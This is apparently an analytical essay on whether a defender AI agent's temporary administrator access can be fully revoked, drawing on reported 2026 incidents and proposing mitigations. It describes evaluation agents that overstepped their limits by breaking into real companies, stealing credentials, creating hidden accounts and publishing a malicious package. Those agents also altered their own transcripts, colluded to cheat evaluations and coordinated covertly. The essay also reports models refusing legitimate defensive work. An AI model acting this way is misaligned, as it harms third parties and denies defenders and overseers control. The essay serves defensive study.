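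Testing only the agent that had the access can miss retained gain. The first agents might have scored zero because their runs were over, but any later agent that could read the store had a way to become an administrator. The assessor also has to test other agents that can reach whatever the first one left. In the running example, those would include a second defender agent that shares a workspace with the first.

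OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 p.m. on July 19, but the agents continued to gain access for hours:

- At 2:43 p.m., they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring software itself.
- At 4:48 p.m., an agent created another administrator account.
- At 5:37 p.m., responders began stopping the test runs.
- At 12:55 a.m. on July 20, responders deleted that account.

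The account existed for about eight hours, but the 956 secrets could remain useful until somebody replaced them. OpenAI doesn't mention replacing them in its description of the clean-up, although it may well have done so.

This time OpenAI went much further, removing the package store from the test environment and beginning a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. By July 23, it had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family and had locked away the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* adds that OpenAI encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access to it.

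On July 29, OpenAI found one more saved version from the same family that was still in use, with little traffic, and shut it down. OpenAI owned the model, controlled the computers it ran on and was looking for copies, but still needed six more days to find this one.

Locking away a model's weights prevents people and programs from running it. What it learned stays in the weights, but any habit it picked up has no effect as long as the lock holds. A company whose defender agent uses a rented model could stop using the model, but only the provider can withdraw the weights.

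### Hugging Face's clean-up

Hugging Face had finished much of its clean-up before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

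OpenAI had found those credentials among files it preserved from an account on an outside storage service, where its agents had kept data and tools. The match helped the two companies work out that they were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files straight away, that clue would have been lost.

Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* summarizes a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left code from their test exercises across its machines, and staff struggled to tell this code from real malicious software. They rebuilt when they were in doubt, so the extent of the clean-up depended on what they couldn't identify as well as on what the agents had changed.

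The Cloud Security Alliance credits mass replacement of credentials, "immutable infrastructure", where staff replace servers with fresh copies instead of repairing them, and AI tools that reconstructed the timeline. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and identify which credentials the intruder had touched. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

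Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which kept the log and the credentials in it inside the company.

None of this work could recover what the agents had copied. They had downloaded four private code repositories and a 731 MB private dataset, and had moved some private data into public places. OpenAI preserved and removed the public files it found on the outside storage account. But in September, more than two months after the break-in, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed much of the agents' behavior from public information alone. The agents had therefore left traces outside both companies that investigators using only internal logs might have missed.

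### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six of those runs, in which a model got into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

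Nobody revoked the agents' access in these cases, because nobody knew they had it. Their access ended when the runs ended, but anything they had taken might still have worked afterward.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

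In the second, Claude Mythos 5 created an email account and then an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which it used to publish a malicious package. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company. The model obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

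PyPI removed the package very quickly, but none of the other leftovers. The removal stopped further downloads but had no effect on the stolen credentials. Anthropic gave PyPI information for identifying the activity, but hasn't described what the package did on the other 14 systems or said whether anyone closed the two accounts.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application while looking for its fictional target. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped. Stopping was better than continuing, but like revocation, it doesn't remove anything the model had already obtained.

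The earliest activity dates from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, identified all three incidents by the next day, and contacted the organizations on July 27. Anyone affected in April went at least 88 days without a warning. The two organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves, and on July 30 it was still trying to reach the third. Until it was warned, an organization had no particular reason to replace a stolen password, though it might have done so routinely.

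Anthropic could find these incidents only because it had kept transcripts of the runs. Those transcripts also remained after the agents lost access, and they probably contain some of the stolen credentials and data. Anthropic planned to publish one transcript with light redactions and withheld the rest for the time being to protect the organizations. In a later post, it said it was still analyzing the incidents in depth and planned an independent review with METR.

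### What removed each leftover

The table covers both sets of incidents.

| Kind | What the agents left | What removed it or ended its use |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts inside the company | 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI | Responders deleted them |
| Accounts elsewhere | An email account and a PyPI account | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Running programs | Six workloads at OpenAI | Responders ended them |
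| Places to exchange messages | 311 repositories in OpenAI's package store | Responders disabled them, and OpenAI later removed the store from the test environment |
| Signing key | Copies in the store and on an outside site | Probably the removal of the store |
| Changes to machines | Footholds at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both companies rebuilt affected systems |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and tokens from Hugging Face | Hugging Face revoked and replaced them |
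| Credentials | Credentials from organizations in Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic began working with two of the organizations after July 27 |
| Copied data | Private code, datasets and database rows | OpenAI removed the public copies it found on one outside account, but nobody can confirm that every copy has gone |
| Published software | The malicious package on PyPI | PyPI removed it after about an hour |
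| Habits from training | Possibly a greater tendency to probe shared systems | OpenAI locked away the weights and stopped using the model |

Deleting 22 accounts during OpenAI's clean-up would have achieved little if the signing key had still worked, so the counts are a poor measure of how much access the agents retained. OpenAI also supplied most of the counts itself, and the METR and Redwood reviewers didn't examine the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

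### Stolen access and granted access

A company that plans to give an agent emergency access has advantages that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic's victims lacked. It knows which agent will have the access, which servers it covers and when it should end. It can save images of those servers beforehand and keep a log the agent can't change. When the access ends, staff should find anything the agent left behind much faster than people who learn about an intrusion 88 days later.

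The grant also gives the agent a head start. The agents at OpenAI took more than six weeks after their first message in the package store to gain administrator rights over it. The defender agent has administrator rights over 400 servers from the first minute, and nobody will treat its use of them as an intrusion. OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about unusual account activity, but a company might expect its defender to create accounts during an emergency.

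Staff can also dismiss a warning because the activity seems innocent. On June 27, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before. Scanning by a defender agent during an attack would seem even more innocent.

The other main difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents. An ordinary agent would therefore probably leave far less behind than these agents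 did, although a password it copied would work for just as long.

But a defender agent may not run with all those safeguards, because the filters that stopped Hugging Face from analyzing its own attack log could also stop the agent from doing its job. The company might then choose a model with weaker restrictions and give it administrator rights during the same emergency.

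## Which grants leave the most behind and what reduces it

An administrator can read and change files, run programs, create accounts, pass on permissions and usually contact people outside the company. A defender agent may not need all of these abilities during an intrusion, and some leave it with far more than others after they are revoked.

### A ranking of grants

There don't seem to be any published measurements of retained gain for different kinds of grant, so ranking them takes some judgment. The table starts with the grant that probably leaves the most behind.

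| Grant | What the agent may keep | Can staff find it? | Can staff remove it? | Main cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code as an administrator | Anything else in this table | Not reliably, because the code can alter records on the same machine | Usually, by rebuilding the machine | Downtime and work on every affected machine |
| Reading | Secrets, and facts about the network and customers | Logs may show which files it opened, but not what it worked out | Staff can replace secrets, but other facts last as long as the agent remembers them | Replacing every exposed secret |
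| Contacting outsiders | Copies, promises and trust outside the company | Only if the company recorded the messages | Only with the outsiders' help | Staff time, and sometimes money |
| Changing its own memory or training | Notes, skills or habits | Notes usually, habits rarely | Yes, if staff saved an earlier version | Losing whatever else the agent has learned since |
| Creating accounts | A working login | Usually, in the list of accounts | Yes, but the account may have created others | Little, if staff find it early |
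| Passing on permissions | Programs that can still act for it | Yes, if the system records every grant | Yes, by recursive revocation | Programs that rely on the permissions stop working |
| Changing data and ordinary settings | Usually very little | Yes, by comparison with a saved copy | Usually, by restoring the copy | Possible loss of later work |

An intrusion at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, illustrates why permission to run code ranks above permission to create accounts. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, the intruder created an account that looked like an employee's and later installed a remote-control program. Staff disabled the account 83 minutes after the first alert and removed the program almost 20 hours after that alert.

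Read access is among the grants that leave the most behind because it can expose both credentials for other systems and facts that nobody can change. The credentials look more dangerous at first, but the company can replace them, so a grant to read customers' medical histories may leave more behind in the long run.

Permission to contact outsiders is most serious when the agent has also read confidential material. If it has read the network diagram, one message can put a copy beyond the company's control. An agent that knows nothing confidential can write to a supplier without disclosing any secrets, although the supplier may come to trust it.

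Training changes the agent itself, so it affects everything the agent does later. It ranks only fourth because a defender agent rarely has any say in it, and because restoring earlier weights removes its effects. It would rank higher for a company that trains its own model on records of emergencies.

Accounts and onward grants matter mainly because they can multiply. An account that can create others may leave any number of them behind, while one that can only read logs adds no more. The current list of permissions doesn't show how many would survive a revocation, because it doesn't show which ones also came from an independent source. *ResidualAuth* illustrates this problem for AI agents.

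A ranking by the harm an agent can do while it has access would look quite different. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) ranks twelve classes of action mostly by how hard they are to reverse, with reading at the bottom and creating sub-agents or giving credentials to other agents at the top. A footnote excludes data leaks from the classification, though a separate rating covers how sensitive the agent's data is. The order suits decisions about which actions need approval, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know what its agent keeps.

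### A narrow read and a broad write

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that this caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

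The deletion was a disaster for PocketOS, but it gave the agent nothing it could use later. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent could delete the database because it had found a long-lived token in a file. Reading that file required far less access than deleting a database, but anyone who had read it could use the token until someone revoked it.

The definition of retained gain gives the same result for the defender agent. Suppose 20 of the company's systems accept any token signed with a certain key, and the agent can't otherwise log in to them. One minute of read access to the file containing the key raises the agent's chance of logging in to each system from about 0 to about 1. With a weight of 1 for each system, the retained gain is about 20. If the company instead lets the agent overwrite customer data on all 400 servers for six hours, the retained gain could be 0, even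 if the agent ruins all the data.

This holds only if the write grant is limited to data. An agent that can change programs or access settings can give itself read access or make another program send it data.

### Answering questions instead of handing over data

A company can keep data away from its agent by putting a program between them that reads the data and answers a limited set of questions. The agent can't alter the program. For example, to find out which of the 60 secrets the attacker has used, the agent could ask whether anyone has used each one from an unfamiliar address since noon. It would learn which secrets to replace without seeing any of them.

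The protection depends on who chooses the questions. With $k$ yes-or-no answers, an agent can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities, so four answers can be enough to identify the master backup among 16 servers. If the agent can write its own questions, it can learn a random 128-bit key in 128 answers by asking for one bit at a time. However, sixty fixed questions about unfamiliar addresses reveal nothing about the keys.

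Free-form database queries are also risky because a command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, isn't necessarily read-only. Waghmare and Sufi warn that it can call functions that have other effects.

The main drawback is that somebody has to anticipate the questions, and an intruder may do something nobody expected. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest granting access in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore, then looks for a plan that needs no more than it already has, and asks for more only if it finds none. They note that two adequate plans for the same task can need very different access. For instance, to check whether a server needs a patch, an agent could read the server's whole configuration or just ask for a version number. However, each further request takes time, which an attacker can use.

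### Using a credential without showing it

Sometimes the agent has to act on a system that requires a password. A separate program called a broker can keep the password and log in on the agent's behalf. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built one that works as follows:

1. The agent asks for permission to perform a particular kind of action, such as sending one type of request to one web address.
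2. The broker checks its policy and returns a handle, which works only in the current session.
3. The agent uses the handle to request the action.
4. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the request isn't a repeat, and that its contents fit the permitted form.
5. The broker adds the credential, carries out the action, and removes any credentials from the result before returning it.

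When the company cancels the handle, the agent has no password left to use.

Jin and colleagues tried to make agents reveal a key for a web service. Two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial. CapSeal, a broker, never leaked it and added about 0.15 milliseconds to each request. The other tests are weaker evidence of its value because none of the systems leaked the keys used to log in to servers remotely or allowed a credential to be used for an unauthorized purpose.

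In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. The broker passed all 16 security checks. In one, it logged in to GitHub without giving the agent access to the key. But it couldn't log in to another service, because it put the key in the wrong part of the request. A company should test every connection beforehand so that it doesn't discover a failure like this during an intrusion.

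A broker also doesn't narrow permissions. Kenney and colleagues scored threats out of 25, based on likelihood and impact. In their judgment, the broker lowers the score for an agent finding a credential from 20 to 4, but the score for excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. For example, if the broker lets the defender agent create accounts, the agent can create one and keep using it after the broker revokes the agent's access.

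Secrets can reach the agent by other routes too. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 add-on packages for agents. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent software often puts whatever a program prints into the model's context. A broker protects a password only if the programs the agent runs don't also have it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that moved all credentials out of the isolated containers in which its agents run, after an audit found credentials scattered through start-up scripts, configuration files and workspaces.

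This is especially a problem for an agent with administrator rights, which can read the files and memory of any program on its servers. CapSeal's protection also assumes that nobody hostile has such rights on the broker's machine. The company therefore has to run the broker somewhere other than the 400 servers and, where possible, give the agent a few fixed commands instead of full control.

Setting this up takes work for every service involved. An analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, cited by Ganesan (2026) in *Agent Authenticator*, found that 53% rely on long-lived keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access. Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, with keys for cloud agents lasting only one task, but hasn't fully built the system. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that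 ties each token to one running program, so no other program can use a copy of it.

### A separate instance for the emergency

The company can give the elevated access to a second instance of the same model, with its own context, memory and workspace, instead of to its everyday agent. The company deletes the second instance after the emergency work is done. The everyday agent never reads the secrets, so they don't have to be removed from its context or memory.

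The company can safely give the emergency instance all of the everyday agent's notes, so that it starts with some knowledge of the network. Passing information back is riskier. The two instances must not share storage, since OpenAI's agents in July found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared store. But the everyday agent needs some account of what happened, or it may undo a repair. A report with fixed fields, such as the server, the action and the time, leaves little room for secrets. It can still contain mistakes, and staff may reconnect an infected server if it is wrongly marked as clean.

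Deleting the instance also deletes the only participant that can answer questions about its decisions. The company could keep it for a few days without network access, but then the secrets in its context would last that long too.

### Withholding the right to create accounts

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that nobody has issued, however capable the agent is. The same reasoning applies to accounts. If staff prepare a patching account and a log-collecting account in advance, give each only the rights it needs, and set both to expire with the emergency, they have no unknown accounts to look for afterward.

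The company also has to withhold rights that are equivalent to creating accounts. An agent that can reset passwords can take over an existing account, and an agent that controls a login server can create accounts regardless of its official permissions. The grant should therefore exclude the servers that manage accounts. If the agent needs an account that nobody prepared, it has to wait for an administrator, who may be busy with the same intrusion.

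### Delaying effects and checking again

Some actions can wait for a person to check them. Railway's website already allowed users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to those requests too.

A delay creates a new risk if the agent's permission ends before the action takes effect. Suppose the defender agent schedules a message at 5:55 p.m. for delivery at 6:10. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service applying an effect check the permission again at that moment, so the mail system would reject the message. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in three agent products that had failed to make such checks properly. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the facts behind the approval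 had changed.

Models can't be relied on to make this check themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks where an approval could change. When they received timely notice of the change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

Delays slow urgent work too much and can also hinder the clean-up. A system that keeps deleted files for 48 hours will keep the agent's deleted notes that long too, unless staff can purge them.

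### Replacing every exposed secret

After the emergency, the company should replace every secret the agent could have read, not only those the logs show it opened. An intruder got into Cloudflare with one access token and three service accounts' credentials, all stolen four weeks earlier in a breach at Okta, Cloudflare's login provider. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of other credentials after that breach, but left these four because staff wrongly believed nobody used them.

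The second clean-up was far larger. The intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 tickets and downloaded 76 code repositories to a Cloudflare server. Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and reinstalled every machine in its global network. The main effort took about six weeks and ended on January 5. What the intruder had read was not the only reason for this work, since the intruder also had administrator rights over one system. But Prince and colleagues say they wanted to stop the intruder from using technical information to get back in.

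If staff have an independent 1% chance of error on each of the 60 secrets, they have only about a 55% chance of replacing them all correctly. Mistakes can also cause outages. In March 2025, Cloudflare engineers replacing a storage service's credentials accidentally installed the new ones on a development version, then deleted the old ones. For 67 minutes, all attempts to store data and about 35% of attempts to read it failed. As Jones explains in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, engineers now have to confirm from the logs that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one.

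A company can prepare to replace its secrets by listing each one, the programs that use it, and a tested way to replace it. Credentials that expire within an hour would make most of this work unnecessary. But Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that moving every system to short-lived credentials may require architectural changes and may have to happen gradually.

### The six-hour emergency with these measures

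Suppose the company had taken all these measures before the intrusion. At noon it starts a separate emergency instance, which does the following over the next six hours:

- It asks a checking program about the 60 secrets and learns that the attacker has probably used seven.
- It patches 330 servers through a broker that offers only fixed commands.
- The standard patch fails on another 20 servers, so an administrator gives it full rights over those. Nine of the 60 secrets are on these servers, including two that the attacker used.
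- It collects logs and runs the recurring scan through accounts that staff prepared.
- It takes the database offline through the broker and records why.
- It drafts the message to the supplier, which an employee checks and sends.

At 6 p.m., the company revokes the instance's access and deletes the instance, and the prepared accounts expire. Staff replace the nine secrets the instance could have read and five others the attacker used. Only seven of these 14 replacements result from the grant, because the attacker had already compromised the other secrets. When the everyday agent could read all 60 secrets, the grant accounted for 53 replacements. Staff also rebuild the 20 servers on which the instance could run anything, compared with the 400 they might have had to rebuild before.

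Several things still remain:

- The supplier knows whatever the message told it.
- The model's provider may have kept text that the instance read.
- Backups may contain the instance's workspace.
- The everyday agent knows what is in the handover report. If the report lists the 350 patched servers, the agent can work out which 50 are still vulnerable.
- The database is offline, and staff have only the instance's notes to explain why.
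- Administrators who watched the instance save servers may trust the everyday agent more, since it runs on the same model and may have the same name.

The added trust could be the largest of these gains, and the everyday agent would benefit from it even though it took no part in the emergency. As before, the company would have to limit who may act on the agent's requests.

The preparation helps more when the company has accurately predicted what the agent will need. If the standard patch had failed on 200 servers instead of 20, the instance would have had full control of half the network, and staff would have had ten times as many servers to rebuild.

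## Whether a defender AI's temporary expansion can be undone

Even the company that prepared for the intrusion couldn't erase everything that the grant left behind. An argument with four premises leads from cases like this to the conclusion that a defender agent's expansion is never wholly temporary:

1. To be useful in an emergency, a grant must reach secrets and systems that nobody could list in advance.
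2. A grant that broad leaves gains that survive revocation.
3. The people who revoke the grant can't find all of those gains.
4. The gains they miss increase what the agent could later do against their wishes.

Each premise is plausible, but each also faces a serious objection.

### Whether a useful grant has to be open-ended

A company that limits the defender AI's temporary access to a list written in advance will probably leave out something important, because nobody knows where an intruder will go.

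A broker that keeps the passwords and logs in on the agent's behalf avoids part of this problem. If the broker can use all 60 of the company's secrets and the agent sees none, the company only has to predict which kinds of action the agent will need. There are far fewer kinds of action than secrets, and isolating machines, installing patches and resetting passwords probably make up much of the work of responding to most intrusions.

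However, the prepared company's standard patch failed on 20 servers, and the agent needed full rights there. Attackers also have reason to look for situations that a defender's fixed commands don't cover, so those commands may fail more often in a real attack than in a rehearsal. A useful grant therefore has to be partly open-ended, and the company can't fully control how large the open-ended part is.

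### Whether gains survive revocation

The company can delete the instance that held the access, which prevents that instance from logging in to anything, however much it read. Most of what an agent reads in six hours probably never leaves its context, and deletion removes that material completely if the provider keeps no record of it.

Deleting the instance doesn't remove the accounts, messages and goodwill it left elsewhere. The company still has a defender agent in the seventh hour, and that agent may benefit from them.

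The company may also want to keep some of what the agent gained. If notes from the emergency make the agent better at repairs, deleting them will leave it less skilled when the next intruder arrives. Staff who have just been through an attack will be tempted to keep the notes, even though they may contain more than advice on repairs.

### Whether staff can find what remains

Rebuilding a server removes a hidden account even if staff haven't found it. A log can record much of what rebuilding can't undo, such as files the agent opened and messages it sent to suppliers. A company that logs everything, rebuilds every machine and replaces every secret can remove much of what the agent left behind without knowing exactly what it did.

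This plan depends on an accurate log. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agents in OpenAI's July incident found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. Keeping the log on a machine the agent can't reach reduces this risk. But even a perfect log records only what an agent read and did, not what it worked out. For example, a reviewer could easily miss that the agent had used two harmless-looking facts in the log to narrow the master backup's location to four servers.

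Cost is another obstacle. A company with no evidence of a hidden account may decide not to rebuild 400 servers, because the downtime could cost more than the intrusion did. So the more realistic worry is that staff won't remove everything, even where they could.

### Whether leftover gains are dangerous

An agent that wants people to stay in control won't use a leftover password against them. It can also give staff a list of the accounts it created, which makes the clean-up easier. But an agent that wanted to keep an account could leave it off the list, so the company still has to check the list against other records.

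What a well-intentioned agent keeps can also be misused later. An attacker might trick the agent into using a password it kept, or the company might switch to a new model that reads the old agent's notes but doesn't share its intentions.

Some gains lose their value by themselves. Suppose that the agent's list of 50 unpatched servers is worth 1 on the day of revocation and half as much every 30 days after that. Its value added up over all future days equals about 43 days at full value:

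$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/30}\,dt=\frac{30}{\ln 2}\approx 43$$

A fact that never goes out of date, such as a customer's medical history, passes this total after 433 days even if it starts out worth only a tenth as much.

Repeated emergencies make this worse. If the company gives the agent elevated access every 30 days and each emergency produces a similar list, the combined value right after each grant approaches 2, because the older lists still have some value. Facts that don't go out of date accumulate without such a limit.

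A model may be able to pursue a plan over time even if it starts every run with an empty context. Agents at OpenAI built on earlier runs through a message board. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, traces the board to a task from which somebody had accidentally left out a file. The agent on that task left a note in the shared package store asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the exchange and began leaving messages too. A model that OpenAI started training on June 11 could benefit from messages that earlier models had written.

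Agents stopped when they finished their tasks, failed or ran out of budget, and others started. Even so, SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* cites outside reviewers' figures that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Starting each run afresh therefore protects a company only if one run can't leave anything for another.

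### Which gains the argument applies to

The argument holds only if at least one gain satisfies all four premises, and many gains don't. A supplier's trust, for example, is hard to remove, but the grant could have been useful without producing it, because the company could have had an employee write to the supplier.

| Gain | How the company can avoid or remove it |
|---|---|
| Copied billing password | Replace every exposed secret, whether or not the agent copied it |
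| Hidden account on a server | Rebuild the server |
| Supplier's trust | Have an employee send the messages |
| Medical histories in the context of one instance | Delete the instance |
| Medical histories in a copy outside the company | No reliable way once the copy exists |

The argument is most convincing for facts the company can't change, when those facts have left the company or the agent that read them keeps running. The company can prevent many of these cases, but probably not all of them in every emergency.

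The claim that such access is "never wholly temporary" is therefore probably true, but it isn't enough to decide whether to grant it. A contractor's access to a company's server room isn't wholly temporary either, and companies still hire contractors. The company needs to know how much will remain after the access is revoked and whether that is worse than what the grant would prevent.

### Comparing the defender with its rivals

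A company may care less about what its agent keeps than about how the agent compares with the next attacker. Attackers have no reason to delete what they learn, and they can choose models that refuse very little. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Defenders may fall behind if they start from nothing after every emergency while attackers keep what they have learned.

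In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a much larger contest of this kind, in which people control 99% of the world's resources and the other 1% is controlled by AIs with goals that people don't share. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. She reasoned that if they divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs, every group should by symmetry get as much as the AIs do.

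Taylor's argument works only if people can compete as well as the AIs can. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano specifies flexible influence, which its holders can decide how to use later, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, an AI that works for people can earn money in exactly the same way as an unaligned AI and pay it into a different account.

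What a defender agent learned during an emergency could help its company against many future attacks, which would make it a form of flexible influence. Deleting it would then give up an advantage that rivals keep. But the knowledge adds to the company's influence only if the agent uses it for the company. Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is most likely to fail because people can't build AIs that reliably do what they want. If the defender agent has goals of its own, letting it keep the knowledge gives an unaligned AI more influence. The company therefore still needs to know whether the agent is well disposed, even if deleting the knowledge would put it at a disadvantage to rivals.

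Christiano lists ten other ways the assumption could fail, and several have counterparts in network defense:

- **Threats.** A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. People who value the world can't copy that strategy. Likewise, a company can't copy an attacker who threatens to publish its customers' records. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the post, points out that Taylor's argument requires a contest in which one side's loss is always the other's gain.
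- **Recklessness.** Some strategies are open only to those who don't mind the damage. An attacker can risk crashing the payroll database, but the defender has to keep it running.
- **Scruples.** People care about how they gain influence as well as how much they gain. A company that won't break into other firms' systems can learn less about its attackers than a rival that will.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objects that a corrigible AI, one that respects its users' wishes and lets them correct it, can't easily be competitive too. It may have to respect its users' mistakes, and they may not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to ask the AI to copy it. Christiano replies that users can give broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that they can later use as they like. Wei Dai suspects that Christiano assumes narrow instructions when arguing that such an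 AI is safe and broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

The defender agent's company faces the same choice. Staff can check an order like "Isolate server 212", but somebody has to think of it first. An order like "Stop the intruder and leave us in control" lets the agent respond to attacks that staff don't understand, but requires much broader access.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful default. He adds that a majority often doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead. A company can do this on its own network. If the attacker and the defender agent both have the billing password, letting the agent keep it doesn't offset the attacker's copy, but replacing the password makes both copies useless. Competition with attackers is therefore a poor reason to let the agent keep its passwords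 and accounts, though it is a better reason to let the agent keep what it learned about the attackers' methods.

### When models refuse defensive work

In July 2026, commercial models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack log, which is evidence that withholding help from defenders also has a downside. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

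Hugging Face calls this an "asymmetry problem". The filters couldn't tell an incident responder from an attacker, while no usage policy restricted the intruder.

Hugging Face hasn't said how long the refusals delayed its analysis, but it finished quickly using an open model on its own machines. A company without the hardware or staff to run such a model would probably have been delayed longer. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later added the company to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its models.

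Hugging Face had chosen to show the models its log, but the providers' filters stopped them from analyzing it. Refusing a request this way differs somewhat from refusing a permission, but both leave a defender without help while an attacker may still be active. The blocked requests had presumably also sent some of the attack data to the providers before Hugging Face switched to a local model.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on a larger scale, using 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models while defending live systems in a US competition. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

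| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement that the user had authorization | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

Saying that the work was authorized apparently made refusal more likely. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is a problem for a defender agent, whose standing instructions would normally say that it has authorization. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request as a person would, and might report a task as complete when part of it failed.

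The study tested three models from 2024, so its refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers as refusals, which raises the rates. The zero refusal rate for log analysis doesn't contradict Hugging Face's experience, because Hugging Face's log was full of attack code.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, studied decisions that people can postpone but can't reverse, such as whether to build on wild land. Building now rules out preservation later, but preserving the land now keeps both options open. If people will soon know more about the land's value, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

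Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the theory with two periods. Let $d=1$ mean committing in the first period and $d=0$ mean waiting. $B_1(d)$ is the benefit in the first period. $B_2(0,\theta)$ and $B_2(1,\theta)$ are the second-period benefits of not being committed and of being committed, and both depend on an unknown fact $\theta$. If people learn $\theta$ before the second period, the option value is

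$$OV=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_2(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning $\theta$, and the second is the best average result of choosing without learning it. The difference is never negative. If commitment has the higher expected benefit in the second period, people should commit now only if

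$$B_1(1)-B_1(0)>OV$$

If it has the lower expected benefit, the immediate advantage of committing must also make up that difference.

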